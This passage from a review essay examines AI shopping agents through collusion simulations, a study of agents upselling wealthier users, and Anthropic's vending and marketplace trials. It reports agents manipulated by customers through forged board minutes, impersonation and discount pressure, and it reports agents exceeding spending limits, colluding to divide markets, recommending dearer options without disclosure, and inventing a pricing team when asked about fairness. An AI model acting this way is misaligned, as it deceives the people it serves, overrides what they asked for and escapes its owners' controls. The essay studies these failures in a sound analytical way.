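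Only one seller rewrote its description in each trial. If all eight did, much of the advantage might cancel out, leaving shoppers with either better information or eight listings full of excessive praise.

### When the shop and the sellers exploit the same agent

Sellers control the wording of their listings, and the shop controls the order in which they appear. Affonso (2026) argues in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that the two can harm shoppers together without agreeing on anything. "Vertical" means that a shop and its sellers are at different levels of the market and do not compete with each other. The name stretches the usual meaning of tacit collusion, because prices in the paper's simulation never change and shoppers are harmed by getting worse products.

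The simulation uses a formula, not a language model, as the shopping agent. The six sellers' products range in quality from 0.90 to 0.20 and in price from 0.49 to 0.32. The formula adds a little to a product's score for quality and subtracts a little for price, then adds bonuses for a high position, a badge, persuasive wording and a decoy (an unattractive option that makes another look better). Wording counts for more near the top of the page.

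The shop chooses how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments, or bids. It also chooses which product gets a badge and whether to show a decoy. Each seller chooses how hard to optimise its description and how much to bid. The shop and sellers are Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error like the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues. Each simulation lasts 20,000 rounds, and Affonso ran 100 for each of four conditions. The shopper's benefit is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

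| Who learns | Shopper's average benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the shop ranks by quality) | 0.303 | – |
| The shop only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| The sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the two effects were independent, they would add up to a loss of 27.0 − 9.6 = 17.4%. The actual loss was 37.1%, more than double. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the 17.4% figure subtracts the benefit that sellers brought when they learned alone. The joint loss was a little over a third greater than the loss when only the shop learned.

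Persuasive descriptions work best near the top of the page. When the shop ranks by quality, they help the best products most, which can benefit shoppers. But when it ranks by bids, weaker products can buy the top places and gain from the same wording. The lowest-quality seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%, slightly more than the one in six it would get if the agent chose at random. Affonso therefore describes the shop as a gatekeeper that determines whether sellers' wording does good or harm.

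### What would have to hold in a real shop

The agent would have to be almost indifferent to quality. In the simulation, the part of its score that depends on quality and price differs by only about 0.05 between the best product and the worst, while being listed first adds 1.30. Affonso bases the size of the position effect on the ACES finding that one model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Gemini's figure was 59%, which would give a much weaker bias. The products in that test were also identical, so it didn't measure how position compares with quality. In ACES, a difference of a quarter of a star in rating was enough to offset a difference of one row in position. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

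Given this indifference, an agent with no biases would choose nearly at random, and the stated weights imply a benefit of about 0.14 for the shopper. That is less than the 0.191 that shoppers got when the shop and sellers were both exploiting the agent. Shoppers did well in the fair market only because an honest ranking and badge steered a biased agent towards the best product. In a market like this one, removing the bias would help shoppers only if the agent also became better at recognising quality.

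The shop would also have to earn its money from bids and lose nothing by disappointing customers. The simulated shop gets no commission on sales, and no customer leaves after a bad purchase. Relying on bids for income also creates a problem for the headline result. When only the shop learns, no seller bids, so by the paper's profit formula every ranking earns the shop nothing. It is unclear what the shop could have learned in that condition, yet the 27.0% loss recorded there is part of the sum that makes the joint harm look more than double.

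The sellers' bids are also puzzling. A winning seller pays at least 0.30, but the three weakest sellers earn less than that on each sale before paying for the bid, so they would lose money every time a bid won them a customer. Real sellers sometimes accept such losses to become known, but they are unlikely to do so forever.

For sellers' learning to harm shoppers, the ranking would have to depend almost entirely on payment. In a further test, Affonso fixed the weight on bids and let only the sellers learn. Their learning helped shoppers by 7% to 9% at every weight from 0 to 0.67, and harmed them by 69% at a weight of 1. The paper calls this a binary switch, but Affonso tested no weights between 0.67 and 1. In this model, giving quality a third of the weight would keep shoppers safe, but a tenth might not be enough.

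The bias would have to last long enough for the shop and sellers to learn it, and learning took about 3,500 rounds on average. A busy shop could make that many sales in a day, so upgrading the model would not protect shoppers for long. Differences between models might protect them better. Affonso assumes that AI systems share the same biases, but in ACES the best position on the page for one model was mediocre for another. A shop serving several models could not fully exploit them all with one page layout, unless it could tell which model was shopping and rearrange the page for it.

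Human review gives only partial protection in the simulation. When shoppers independently overrode half of the agent's choices, they still lost 15.1%. Affonso argues that competition law would miss this kind of harm because the shop and sellers never communicate or respond to each other's actions. The claim that they never respond is too strong for the simulation, where every learning program reads the recent averages of the sellers' bids and wording before it acts. But reading averages is very different from making an agreement, and selling prominence to the highest bidder is already a familiar business practice.

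## Personal agents that choose dearer options for richer users

The agents in the ACES mock shop saw only a page of products, so their biases could only concern what was on that page. A personal agent also reads about the person it works for. KIOS's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports Meta's claim that more than ten million people in the United States and Canada set up its new agent, Muse, within six weeks of its launch. When one retired user let Muse clear out his inbox, it found that some shirts he had bought were now on sale for less. It suggested he ask for the difference, and he eventually got $54.11 back.

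The inbox an agent reads to give such help also reveals roughly how much its owner earns. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents with inbox access recommend more expensive options to richer people who make the same request.

### Thirty-two people called Alex

The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex. Each profile describes Alex's finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and each of these has two versions. For example, Alex either has a high net worth or lives from one pay cheque to the next. Every combination occurs once (2⁵ = 32), so each of the 16 wealthy profiles has a poor counterpart that differs only in finances.

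The agent searched a catalogue of 200 invented options. One catalogue listed flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883. Another listed health insurance plans for one Colorado postal code, priced from $85 to $1,350 a month. The third listed doctoral programmes in computer science, with net costs from −$20,000 a year (the student receives more than they pay) to $61,000. Prices were the same for every user. The agent recommended five options without buying any, and the researchers averaged their prices. The gap is the average for wealthy profiles minus the average for poor ones.

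Each Alex made four requests: one with no preference, one for the cheapest option, one for the best, and one with a price limit (or, for doctoral programmes, full funding). The researchers combined each request with five opening lines that gave no hint of wealth, such as "I need to make a decision soon", for 20 trials per profile. Across all profiles, 13 models, three catalogues and 13 ways of giving the agent some or all of the personal information, that makes 324,480 trials. A control condition without any personal information presumably makes up the rest of the reported 325,000.

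### The size of the gaps

In the main condition, the agent could look up all five parts of the profile but did not have to. The table shows the gaps averaged over the four requests. A dash marks a result the researchers excluded because fewer than half of the model's answers were valid. Gemini models sometimes invented options not in the catalogue.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
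|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
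| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Opus 4.8's insurance gap is about $3,400 a year. Its gaps for flights and insurance are each more than a fifth of the catalogue's price range, while its gap for doctoral programmes is only about 4% of the range.

The paper's main finding is that 8 of the 13 models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users. These appear to be the eight with valid results in all three catalogues and a sizeable price gap in most of them. The count may be too low, because the three Gemini models also have price gaps of more than $100 on flights.

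Larger models were no safer, and for flights the gap grew with size among both the Claude models and the three original GPT-5 models. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*, the paper has not been peer reviewed, and OpenAI told Bloomberg that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

### Finding out that a user is rich, and acting on it

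A user's wealth can affect a recommendation only if the agent finds out about it and uses it in making the choice. Most models readily looked up the user's finances, six of them in every trial, although the task only required searching a catalogue. Qwen3.5-2B looked them up in only 30% of trials, which probably explains why its gap is so small.

GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, yet its flight gap was only $13. Qwen3.5-9B looked them up in 95% and had a gap of $138. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn that a user is rich without using the fact, so developers should be able to train models not to use it. But GPT-5-nano also had an insurance gap of $56. When the researchers put the whole profile into its prompt, as a chatbot's memory might, its gaps rose to $64 for flights and $128 for insurance. GPT-5-nano can evidently connect wealth with price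 but does so less than the other models, for reasons the study does not explain.

Nobody told the agents to favour dearer options, and no seller paid for the recommendations. The models also agree closely on which of the 32 users should get dearer recommendations, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 between the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests a common source, perhaps similar training text, more than a commercial decision by one company. A second agent could sometimes have caught a mistake caused by position bias, because that bias differed between models, but here it would probably be as biased as the first.

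### Wealth in the inbox

In other conditions, the agent had an inbox of ten emails instead of a profile, with two emails for each part of the profile. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users. An email headed "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in the rich user's version and wages of $31,400 in the poor user's.

When the agents could see only the subject lines, no model had a gap clearly different from zero. With the full inbox, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile, so emails unrelated to travel were enough to change which flights the agents recommended. But it is easy to infer wealth from a tax return, so the study is weaker evidence of how well agents detect wealth from subtle hints.

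Some gaps were larger when the agent could open only two emails. Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's was $175 with two and $91 with all ten. Gemini nearly always chose to open financial emails, and the researchers suspect that reading more emails dilutes the financial information. A user who limits an agent to a couple of emails to protect their privacy could therefore get more expensive recommendations than one who lets it read the whole inbox.

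### Asking for the cheapest option

An agent asked for the cheapest flight does not need to consider the user's income. Yet in response to this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 were only $21 and $20. The paper describes stated preferences as having relatively little effect, which fits the results for Gemini but not for the other two models. Opus's gap averaged $198 over all four requests, so it must have been far larger when users did not ask for a low price.

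The models seldom disclosed that they had weighed price against other factors, and they usually presented the more expensive flight without mentioning a cheaper one. Meta says Muse checks with its user before buying anything, but a user who sees only the chosen flight has no reason to object.

Telling an agent to be loyal to the customer can also have the opposite effect. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the Princeton and University of Washington study of sponsored flights, in which the prompt suggested that the agent favour certain airlines. It gives the number of models that recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time as 18 of 23, not 15. When the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended fewer sponsored flights. However, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended them more often in nearly every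 case, often more than 90% of the time.

### Setting a price limit

In the wealth experiment, a numerical limit narrowed the gap more than the word "cheapest" did. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell to nearly zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent interprets "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can comfortably afford, which it can't do with "under $200".

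An agent that obeys the limit can choose only flights between $91 and $200, so the gap between richer and poorer users cannot exceed $109, even if every rich user gets the most expensive flight allowed. But a limit does not guarantee a low price, because the agent can still choose any flight within that range. Someone who would have been happy with the $91 flight may still pay $199. To set a good limit, users have to know roughly what a purchase should cost, which is easier for a familiar flight than for health insurance.

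Precise goals helped in an unrelated test by Wadi and Ma, in which eight models shopped for coffee. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* reports that when the models were charged a pretend $10 for each look at a product detail, they found the lowest price by weight in 29% of sessions with a vague goal and 83% with an exact one. Even a precise request doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, but a payment protocol can enforce a spending limit from outside the model.

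### Hiding personal details

An obvious remedy is to hide the sensitive information. When the researchers blocked the financial part of the profile, the flight gaps shrank to between −$11 and $17. The design made this result almost inevitable, because each wealthy Alex has a poor twin with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood. Once the finances are hidden, the agent has no information that distinguishes the twins.

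Real people's wealth tends to correlate with their job and address, so an agent could often guess a user's finances even if the user had hidden them. Priyanshu and colleagues warn of this, but a comparison between twins cannot detect it. To detect it, they would have to hide the finances and compare an executive in a rich neighbourhood with an hourly worker in a poor one. Their 32 profiles include such people.

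Hiding other details often made matters worse. Without the user's job, the gap widened in 12 of the 13 models for flights and in 12 of 13 for insurance, although some of the Gemini figures are unreliable. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. (The paper's main text says $151, which does not match the 40%, and The News International wrongly attributes the rise to GPT-5.)

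The abstract attributes this to agents inferring wealth from the remaining signals, but the finances were still visible, so agents had no need to infer it. A simpler explanation is that an agent averages the clues it has. Suppose it gives equal weight to five clues, each counting as 1 for a rich user and 0 for a poor one. Changing the finances from poor to rich raises the average by 1/5. If the agent sees only four clues, the same change raises it by 1/4, which is 25% more. Averaging would also explain why the gap was largest when agents read only the two financial emails. It fits the other results less well. For instance, hiding the user's health usually made the flight gap slightly smaller. Perhaps agents average only the clues related to money.

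A user may also be too late to hide anything from an agent. In Boston 25 News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, points out that a user can withdraw an agent's access but cannot take back the data it has already seen. A user who does hide their finances from an agent also cannot ask it for help with a budget.

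### Bias or sensible personalisation?

The case for personalisation is that an agent shops badly when it knows nothing about its user. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to buy headphones with no further detail, which leaves the agent to guess what kind of person will wear them. A good human assistant would book a wealthy employer on a direct flight without asking. The more expensive recommendations in the wealth experiment did tend to be better, with more direct flights, lower insurance deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) and higher-ranked universities.

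An extra dollar also matters less to someone who has many. Wu and colleagues write a customer's benefit from a flight as

benefit = V − c / w

where V is what the flight is worth to the customer, c is its price and w is the customer's total wealth. An extra $700 takes 35% of the wealth of someone with $2,000, but 0.35% of that of someone with $200,000. So even a small improvement in V can justify the dearer flight for the second person.

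But if V is the same for both flights, the formula favours the cheaper one, however rich the customer is. Wu and colleagues treat their two flights as equally good, yet on average the models recommended the dearer, sponsored one to 64% of high-status users and 49% of low-status ones. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly distinguished between the two groups. Reasoning seemed to reduce position bias, but here it widened the difference, mainly because the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to high-status users. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the dearer flight may be better on a route such as New York to Mumbai, and that a richer traveller would be more likely to pay extra for a preferred airline. That is plausible, but a higher price is weak evidence of quality. In a laboratory experiment described in ProMarket,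 265 people bought clothes on Amazon with real money, and those who took advice from a chatbot tended to spend more without getting better products.

The other objection concerns loyalty. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that people can trust a lawyer or an estate agent partly because fiduciary duties oblige them to put the client's interests first. In Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*, Niloofar Mireshghallah, who co-wrote the wealth study, argues similarly that an assistant with access to her inbox does not have permission to override her spending priorities. Many wealthy people are careful with money, and an agent cannot identify them from a bank balance.

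Agents may also use information about wealth as part of a broader tendency to use whatever they know. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that stored memories influence unrelated tasks and change the details of an agent's actions. In its tests, agents wrongly went along with a user's existing beliefs 19% of the time without memory and 37% to 45% of the time with it. Choosing a more expensive flight would be easier to defend if the agent had considered what a rich traveller wants than if it had merely let a tax return affect its choice.

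When the user states no preference, recommending a more expensive option to a richer person could be either bias or good service. The study does not show which, because it measured prices and not whether anyone was better off. But the profile affected the two groups unequally. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, an agent with the profile recommended options 36 percentile points higher in the price ranking for wealthy users and only 2 points lower for poor users, and the 2-point drop could be due to chance. This looks more like upselling than like fitting each person's budget, unless the uninformed agent's choices were already so cheap that there was little room to go lower.

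The defence fails when the user asks for the cheapest option, because the user has already indicated how much comfort they want to pay for. A gap of $208 is therefore bias. Users who asked for the most comfortable flight got more expensive recommendations whether they were rich or poor, but the gap between them remained. If the poor users got less comfortable flights, the agent overrode their wishes too, by deciding what they could afford. An agent could avoid both mistakes by showing the cheapest suitable option next to the one it recommends, with the difference in price. The researchers did not test this.

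## Two trials with real goods: Anthropic's shop and its office marketplace

Most of the evidence so far, including the flight recommendations to Alex, comes from invented markets. Anthropic has run two trials in which people exchanged real goods. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, a Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and many of the customers tried to trick it. In Project Deal, in December 2025, agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them, and the people taking part had little reason to cheat each other.

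### How customers got discounts and free goods

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its prompt, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, the company behind the Vending-Bench Arena, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

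Employees got numerous discount codes from Claudius just by pressing for them on Slack. Claudius let many other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, a heavy metal block that became popular after one employee jokingly asked for one. Another employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

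Claudius also lost money without any pressure from customers. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, and the steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of cubes that it then sold at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. These were ordinary business mistakes, but Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave away the codes and free goods because its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, Claudius was biased in favour of its customers, and they learned to exploit that bias.

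The same thing happened in other offices. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One of them, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" that priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. When a second customer asked for a thousand of these credits, the agent misunderstood and offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000. After he pointed out the mistake, it gave him $50,000 of credit and let him pay the $1,000 out of it.

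Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, though the loss was only on paper, since the shop had about $1,000 in its account and could never have honoured the credit. The agent cancelled its happy-hour orders after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable. The customer had held the agent to its own absurd offer and had not lied about the price.

### Claims of authority and forged documents

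Customers who did lie often fooled the agents. The software showed the agents only a Slack user's name, so some people copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. They never got the laptops, because a person still had to approve each purchase.

An unsupported claim about other people could also sway Claudius. During a second-phase vote on a name for the shop's new supervising agent, an employee said that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this. The same employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had become chief executive. The people running the trial had to give the post back to the agent.

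By December 2025, Anthropic had also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom, partly because its own staff were losing interest in tricking Claudius. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* summarises the newspaper's account. The trial lasted three weeks. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own. The reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock. Futurism reports that the agent also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the order or the limit failed.

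The size of the loss is unclear. Slashdot's headline gives it as hundreds of dollars, while OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports more than $1,000. The OECD piece is an AI-generated summary that also covers the office shops.

According to the news aggregator Particle News, reporters used fabricated PDFs and fake board minutes to persuade the system to stop seeking a profit and to sideline its supervising agent. This brief, second-hand summary does not establish which document had which effect. Forged minutes would be effective against an agent that takes orders from a board and accepts a convincing document as proof of them. Such an agent needs another way to check that the board gave the orders.

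A later agent, Andon Labs' Vendo, did refuse a request backed by a forged letter. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo before a conference in June. One of them had Claude write a letter on fake hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved.

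However, the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, and Claudius had refused to order sensitive items in 2025 even while it was giving snacks away. If the letter asked for something similar, Vendo may have refused because of the goods rather than because it recognized the forgery. A forged letter approving free wine would have been a better test of whether Vendo could recognize one.

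Vendo also had trouble with ordinary work, losing track of several orders, recording some items as bought when they weren't, and ordering everything the night before the conference. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that he doesn't think people could do much better than the agent now running Anthropic's vending machine. He built that system, and the article gives no accounts to support his claim.

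### Better tools and required procedures

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, describes a more successful shop. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for its stock, look up past dealings with customers and check prices in a web browser. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered their goods. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, although the business had expanded to New York and London.

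Anthropic counts required procedures among its most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It quoted higher prices and longer waits than before, but they were more realistic. Knowing an item's cost also better prepares a shopkeeper for customers who ask for a lower price.

The report gives no separate figure for the effect of procedures or of any one tool. Anthropic changed the model, prompts and tools over the same period, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The research requirement was only an instruction in the prompt, whereas the approval step that stopped the MacBook order was a structural safeguard.

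### The supervising agent

Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

Cash was much less strict than these figures suggest. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which lost the shop the full price of a sale.

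This could leave a shop worse off. Suppose, for example, that it used to give 100 discounts of $1 and 20 refunds of $3, costing $160 in total. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give 20 discounts and 60 refunds, which cost $200. Anthropic does not report the amounts needed for the real calculation, but it concedes that the shop may have made money despite its chief executive.

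Even the fall in discounts may not be entirely due to Cash. Anthropic says better prompts helped Claudius with this problem, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. With fewer requests, Claudius would give fewer discounts even if it were as easy to persuade as before.

### Why the supervisor shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses

Cash and Claudius had many of the same blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to their running on the same underlying model. In one case, an engineer asked to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts.

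A supervisor is useful to the extent that it catches the mistakes the first agent makes. The chance that a bad request gets past both is

a × s

where a is the chance that the shopkeeper accepts it, and s is the chance that the supervisor then approves it. Suppose a is 10%. If the supervisor makes unrelated mistakes and also approves 10% of bad requests, only 1% get past both. But if the excuse that persuaded the shopkeeper persuades the supervisor 80% of the time, 8% do. The second agent has then hardly helped, although it may look just as careful when tested alone.

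Anthropic did not measure s, and Cash's 89% approval rate is not a substitute because some of the requests were probably reasonable, such as a refund for something that never arrived. The onion contract shows only that both agents could miss the same problem.

Agents can also make each other perform worse. Claudius and Cash sometimes chatted all night and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs found that its agents often used their most grandiose language with each other, and that in extreme cases a false sense of urgency stopped them using their tools efficiently. Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered branded clothes and other merchandise. The company attributes this partly to a clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

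A supervisor model from another company might reduce the overlap, but it would not catch biases that both companies' models share, like the one in the wealth experiment. A structural safeguard, such as software that blocks any sale below cost unless a person approves it, would be more reliable.

People provided that kind of check in these offices. Human reviewers stopped the $5 MacBooks and also blocked an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which an agent tried to license new algorithms for a customer who was pretending to have $1 million.

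### Four markets for the same belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) tested agents on both sides of a trade. Sixty-nine employees volunteered for a one-week market, and each got a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

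Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants later met to exchange the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total. They learned which market was real, and how the four differed, only after completing a survey.

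The table gives the advantage of being represented by Opus. The last column shows approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Anthropic's reported p-values.

| Measure | Advantage of Opus | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.9 to 3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Price of the same item, sold by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | $0.90 to $6.40 |
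| Price received as a seller, all markets | $2.68 higher | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Price paid as a buyer, all markets | $2.45 lower | $0.50 to $4.40 |

The direction of the price effects is fairly clear, but their size is not. The $3.64 figure comes from only 44 items. The estimates in the last two rows use all 782 deals in the four markets and account for which model was on the other side. They could still be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, because Anthropic randomised the models but not the deals they made.

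Items sold for about $20 on average, so a difference of around $2.50 is roughly an eighth of the price. The average participant in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, counting both purchases and sales, so the difference would add up to about $14. Opus users also completed more deals, though some of these may have been deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

Some of Anthropic's examples show much larger price differences. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, probably because the two groups bought different mixes of items.

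A participant could not easily make up for a weaker model by asking it to bargain harder. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for them paid no less. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest effect, and Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompts do affect how well their agents perform.

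### What participants noticed

In the survey, participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages may hide unfair deals, depending on how the survey labelled the two ends. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, an agent that did well in both roles would lower the ratings when selling and raise them when buying, and its average could still be close to 4.

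Satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, but they also showed no clear difference. Opus deals scored 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Participants also ranked the four complete sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one.

A majority of the 28 people preferred Opus, but at least 20 would have had to do so for the result to be statistically significant. The rankings therefore do not show that people were unable to tell the difference. It is safer to conclude that any difference in satisfaction was too small for this survey to detect. Participants also had an advantage over ordinary customers, because they could compare the results of all four markets.

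### What small groups can and cannot show

Project Vend is good evidence that certain tricks can work, but it doesn't show how often they would work in an ordinary shop. One sale of $50,000 in credit for $1,000 proves only that an agent can make such a sale. Andon Labs reports that people in its client offices usually made several attempts a day to fool each agent. Most shops have fewer customers who do this for fun, though a real fraudster might try harder. The older models in these trials may also be easier to trick than current ones.

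Project Deal supports a stronger comparison because it assigned Haiku at random in the mixed markets, so the volunteers' enthusiasm can't explain why Opus users got better prices. But all the participants worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and their enthusiasm may explain why 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The price gap might be larger or smaller among strangers. These participants were spending their employer's money and would see the other party at work the next day. One told his agent that he wanted colleagues to see him as nice and "not a haggler". Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, so the trial provides little evidence about fraud or about companies that train agents to exploit weaker ones. A professional trader might gain much more than $2.50 from a weak opponent, or find that the opponent refused to trade.

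### Losses that nobody complains about

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake he could see as soon as he collected it. A person whose agent sells a bike for $38 can't see that the price was low, because nobody tells them that another agent would have got $65.

More experience would not necessarily help a person notice the price gap between the two models. Judging by the reported uncertainty, the price difference varied by about $9 from item to item among the 44 items that both models sold. The average of five such comparisons would typically be off by about $4, more than the $3.64 gap. A person would need around 25 comparisons to see the gap with reasonable confidence, and in a normal market they would have none, since each item sells only once.

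Victims can complain only if they know something went wrong. A reputation system based on users' ratings has the same weakness. Given the fairness scores from Project Deal, it would rank the Haiku and Opus agents equally, and users might reasonably choose the cheaper one. The developer of a weak agent would lose few customers and have little commercial reason to improve its bargaining.

Customers who become suspicious may not get a reliable answer by asking the agent. When Petersson asked one of Andon Labs' agents who made sure that its prices were fair, it invented a pricing team and, when he asked for names, gave four. A marketplace's sales records would be more useful than the agent's assurances or users' ratings. With enough sales of similar goods, the marketplace could compare the prices that different agents obtained, but it would still need an incentive to tell the people who were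 losing money.

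## Penalties, sanctions and new competitors as remedies for collusion

Sellers profit when their agents collude, so the remedy usually has to come from a regulator, a marketplace or a competitor willing to charge less. In two simulations, such remedies, which changed what agents could earn, reduced collusion more than simply telling the agents in the prompt not to collude, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the main figures.

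### Dividing a market without messages

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used a market in which agents choose how much to produce, and the total output determines the price. Economists call this Cournot competition. Two firms each make products A and B. One makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. The price of each product is

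price = 100 − Q / 2

where Q is the number of units the two firms make of it.

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. The agents cannot write to each other, but they can see past prices and market shares, so each can learn to stay out of the other's market. The experiment repeats, with newer models, a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which agents divided the market this way.

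The researchers ran the market under three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms. In the third, the firms faced public rules, with monitoring and sanctions. Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three of which combined different models.

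### From suspicion to sanction and back

Two ordinary programs enforce the public rules. A detector checks each round's results for four signs: both firms changing their output in the same direction at once, their outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. If a sign crosses its threshold, the detector opens a case. A second program then applies the sanction. It can take only steps listed in a rulebook fixed before the run, and it records every step in a permanent log.

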